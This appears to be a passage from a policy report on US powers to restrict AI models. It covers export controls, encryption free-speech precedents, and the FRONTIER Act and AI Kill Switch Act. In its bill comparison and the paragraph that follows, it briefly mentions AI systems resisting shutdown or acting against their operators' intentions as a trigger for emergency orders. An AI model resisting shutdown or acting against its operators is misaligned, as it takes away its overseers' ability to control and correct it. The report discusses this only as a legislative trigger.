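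The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The department has a good argument for requiring one when an answer itself contains controlled technology, such as details of a weapon, because the rules already cover sharing such technology with foreigners. It is harder to explain why a foreign doctor would need a licence to ask for help with a rota.

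The Atlantic Council also objects that export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, while the June order stopped all use by foreign nationals. It calls this a poor fit, which is a weaker claim than calling it illegal. Anthropic complied, and no court is known to have ruled on the controls before they ended.

A company that wanted to sue would have a difficult case. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, including its protection of free speech.

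### Are weights or answers speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that these controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and because industry pressed for change. Several people challenged the controls as limits on free speech. By 2000, the government had largely dismantled them.

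Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that the government's licensing rules unlawfully restrained his speech, though the judges stressed that they were not ruling on all software. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

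In 2000, another appeals court held, in a case brought by law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said that national security could outweigh this protection, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. The government had won an earlier case, in which Philip Karn could export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. None of these cases reached the Supreme Court.

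These cases therefore established, at most, that source code can be speech and that the government needs a good reason to restrict it. They didn't settle whether the same is true of model weights. People write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training. A developer could reply that researchers learn from weights too, and that publishing them shares knowledge. The cases are even less help to a customer who has lost access to a hosted service, because she never receives the code or the weights.

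Answers look more like speech, since most are ordinary sentences. Even if a model has no rights, American users might claim a right to read what it writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Foreigners outside the United States generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so the hospital in Utrecht would have to rely on a challenge by the developer or American users.

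The government would have a stronger case for blocking working attack code than for objecting to an opinion. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of its release. Such a demand would raise a much clearer free-speech problem than a limit on who can use the model's hacking tools, but no one could challenge it until someone found out about it.

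### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would give the government explicit power to restrict models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers large commercial systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop.

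| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident | An incident that has occurred, such as an AI resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million |
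| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable after a new finding | None |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not required, but the company must notify users where practicable |
| Notice to Congress | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Court review | Only after a final order, with an exception for some constitutional claims | The company has 60 days to ask for it |

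The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a limit on channels. An order could restrict a model for particular people, for particular uses, or through "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore close one careless reseller without taking Heron away from everyone else. But the Act doesn't set a number of outlets, and an order has to identify an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary thief using a hospital's login page wouldn't be enough to justify one.

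The AI Kill Switch Act mostly covers systems that act against their operators' intentions. Deliberate misuse would trigger it only if the facts also matched one of the listed incidents. Under the Act, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. That could let a hospital keep working during a shutdown like the one in June.

Both sponsors introduced their bills on 23 July, and neither bill had become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu's bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that he wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its sponsors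 were rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws but had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, though members can reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest from both parties in rules for frontier models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

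### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Published criteria would help most against secret favouritism. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. These rules would protect a developer whose model officials want to restrict. The Democrats in the hypothetical election would also need what RUSI proposes, which is published rules for choosing partners. Officials could still choose their friends under a vague rule such as "trustworthy organisations", but if the rule were "organisations that run critical software and pass this security inspection", the Democrats could ask for an inspection and compare results.

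Time limits would help foreign customers less than they seem to. The Atlantic Council suggests that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence, and the FRONTIER Act's limits are 45 and 90 days. The June controls ended after 18 days, so none of these limits would have shortened them. The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order, which might have helped a little. Time limits are more useful against restrictions that nobody would otherwise get round to ending.

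Judicial review could protect a company that officials wanted to punish, but under the FRONTIER Act, a court generally couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. An official could therefore suspend a critic's model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. The official couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, and the developer could get a hearing within the Commerce Department. But 45 days is a long time for a developer to be without its main product while a competitor is still selling. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer could go to court sooner, though the order would remain in force unless the court intervened.

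Both bills give developers a right to appeal. A hospital that lost access to Heron because of an order would have to hope that the developer fought the order, and the developer might prefer to make a deal.

Notice to Congress could expose a president who blocked one company to help another. The Atlantic Council proposes giving the government 48 hours to send its written finding to the relevant committees. Democrats will control those committees from January, so a Republican administration would have to explain itself to people with a reason to check. But notice works only if the government issues a formal order that it can report. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 when officials asked, though they issued no public order.

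The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure, but would have to be willing to do so. Officials could also give a different reason for the limit, such as needing time to protect government computers. The Center for American Progress would go further and let Congress overturn some restrictions.

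Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access for allies. The United States could agree in advance on a list of allied hospitals, power companies and security agencies that would keep access to a model during an emergency unless there was evidence against them. In June, Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, but it could have checked whether an account belonged to an organisation on a list. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt these organisations, since orders can apply to particular groups, but its emergency section doesn't require an exemption.

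A guarantee could still fail in a crisis, when the hospital would need it most. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but a lawsuit takes longer than 90 minutes. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore combine guarantees with domestic computers that can run open-weight models. The hospital in Utrecht could then keep checking its booking system during a shutdown, though probably with a weaker model.
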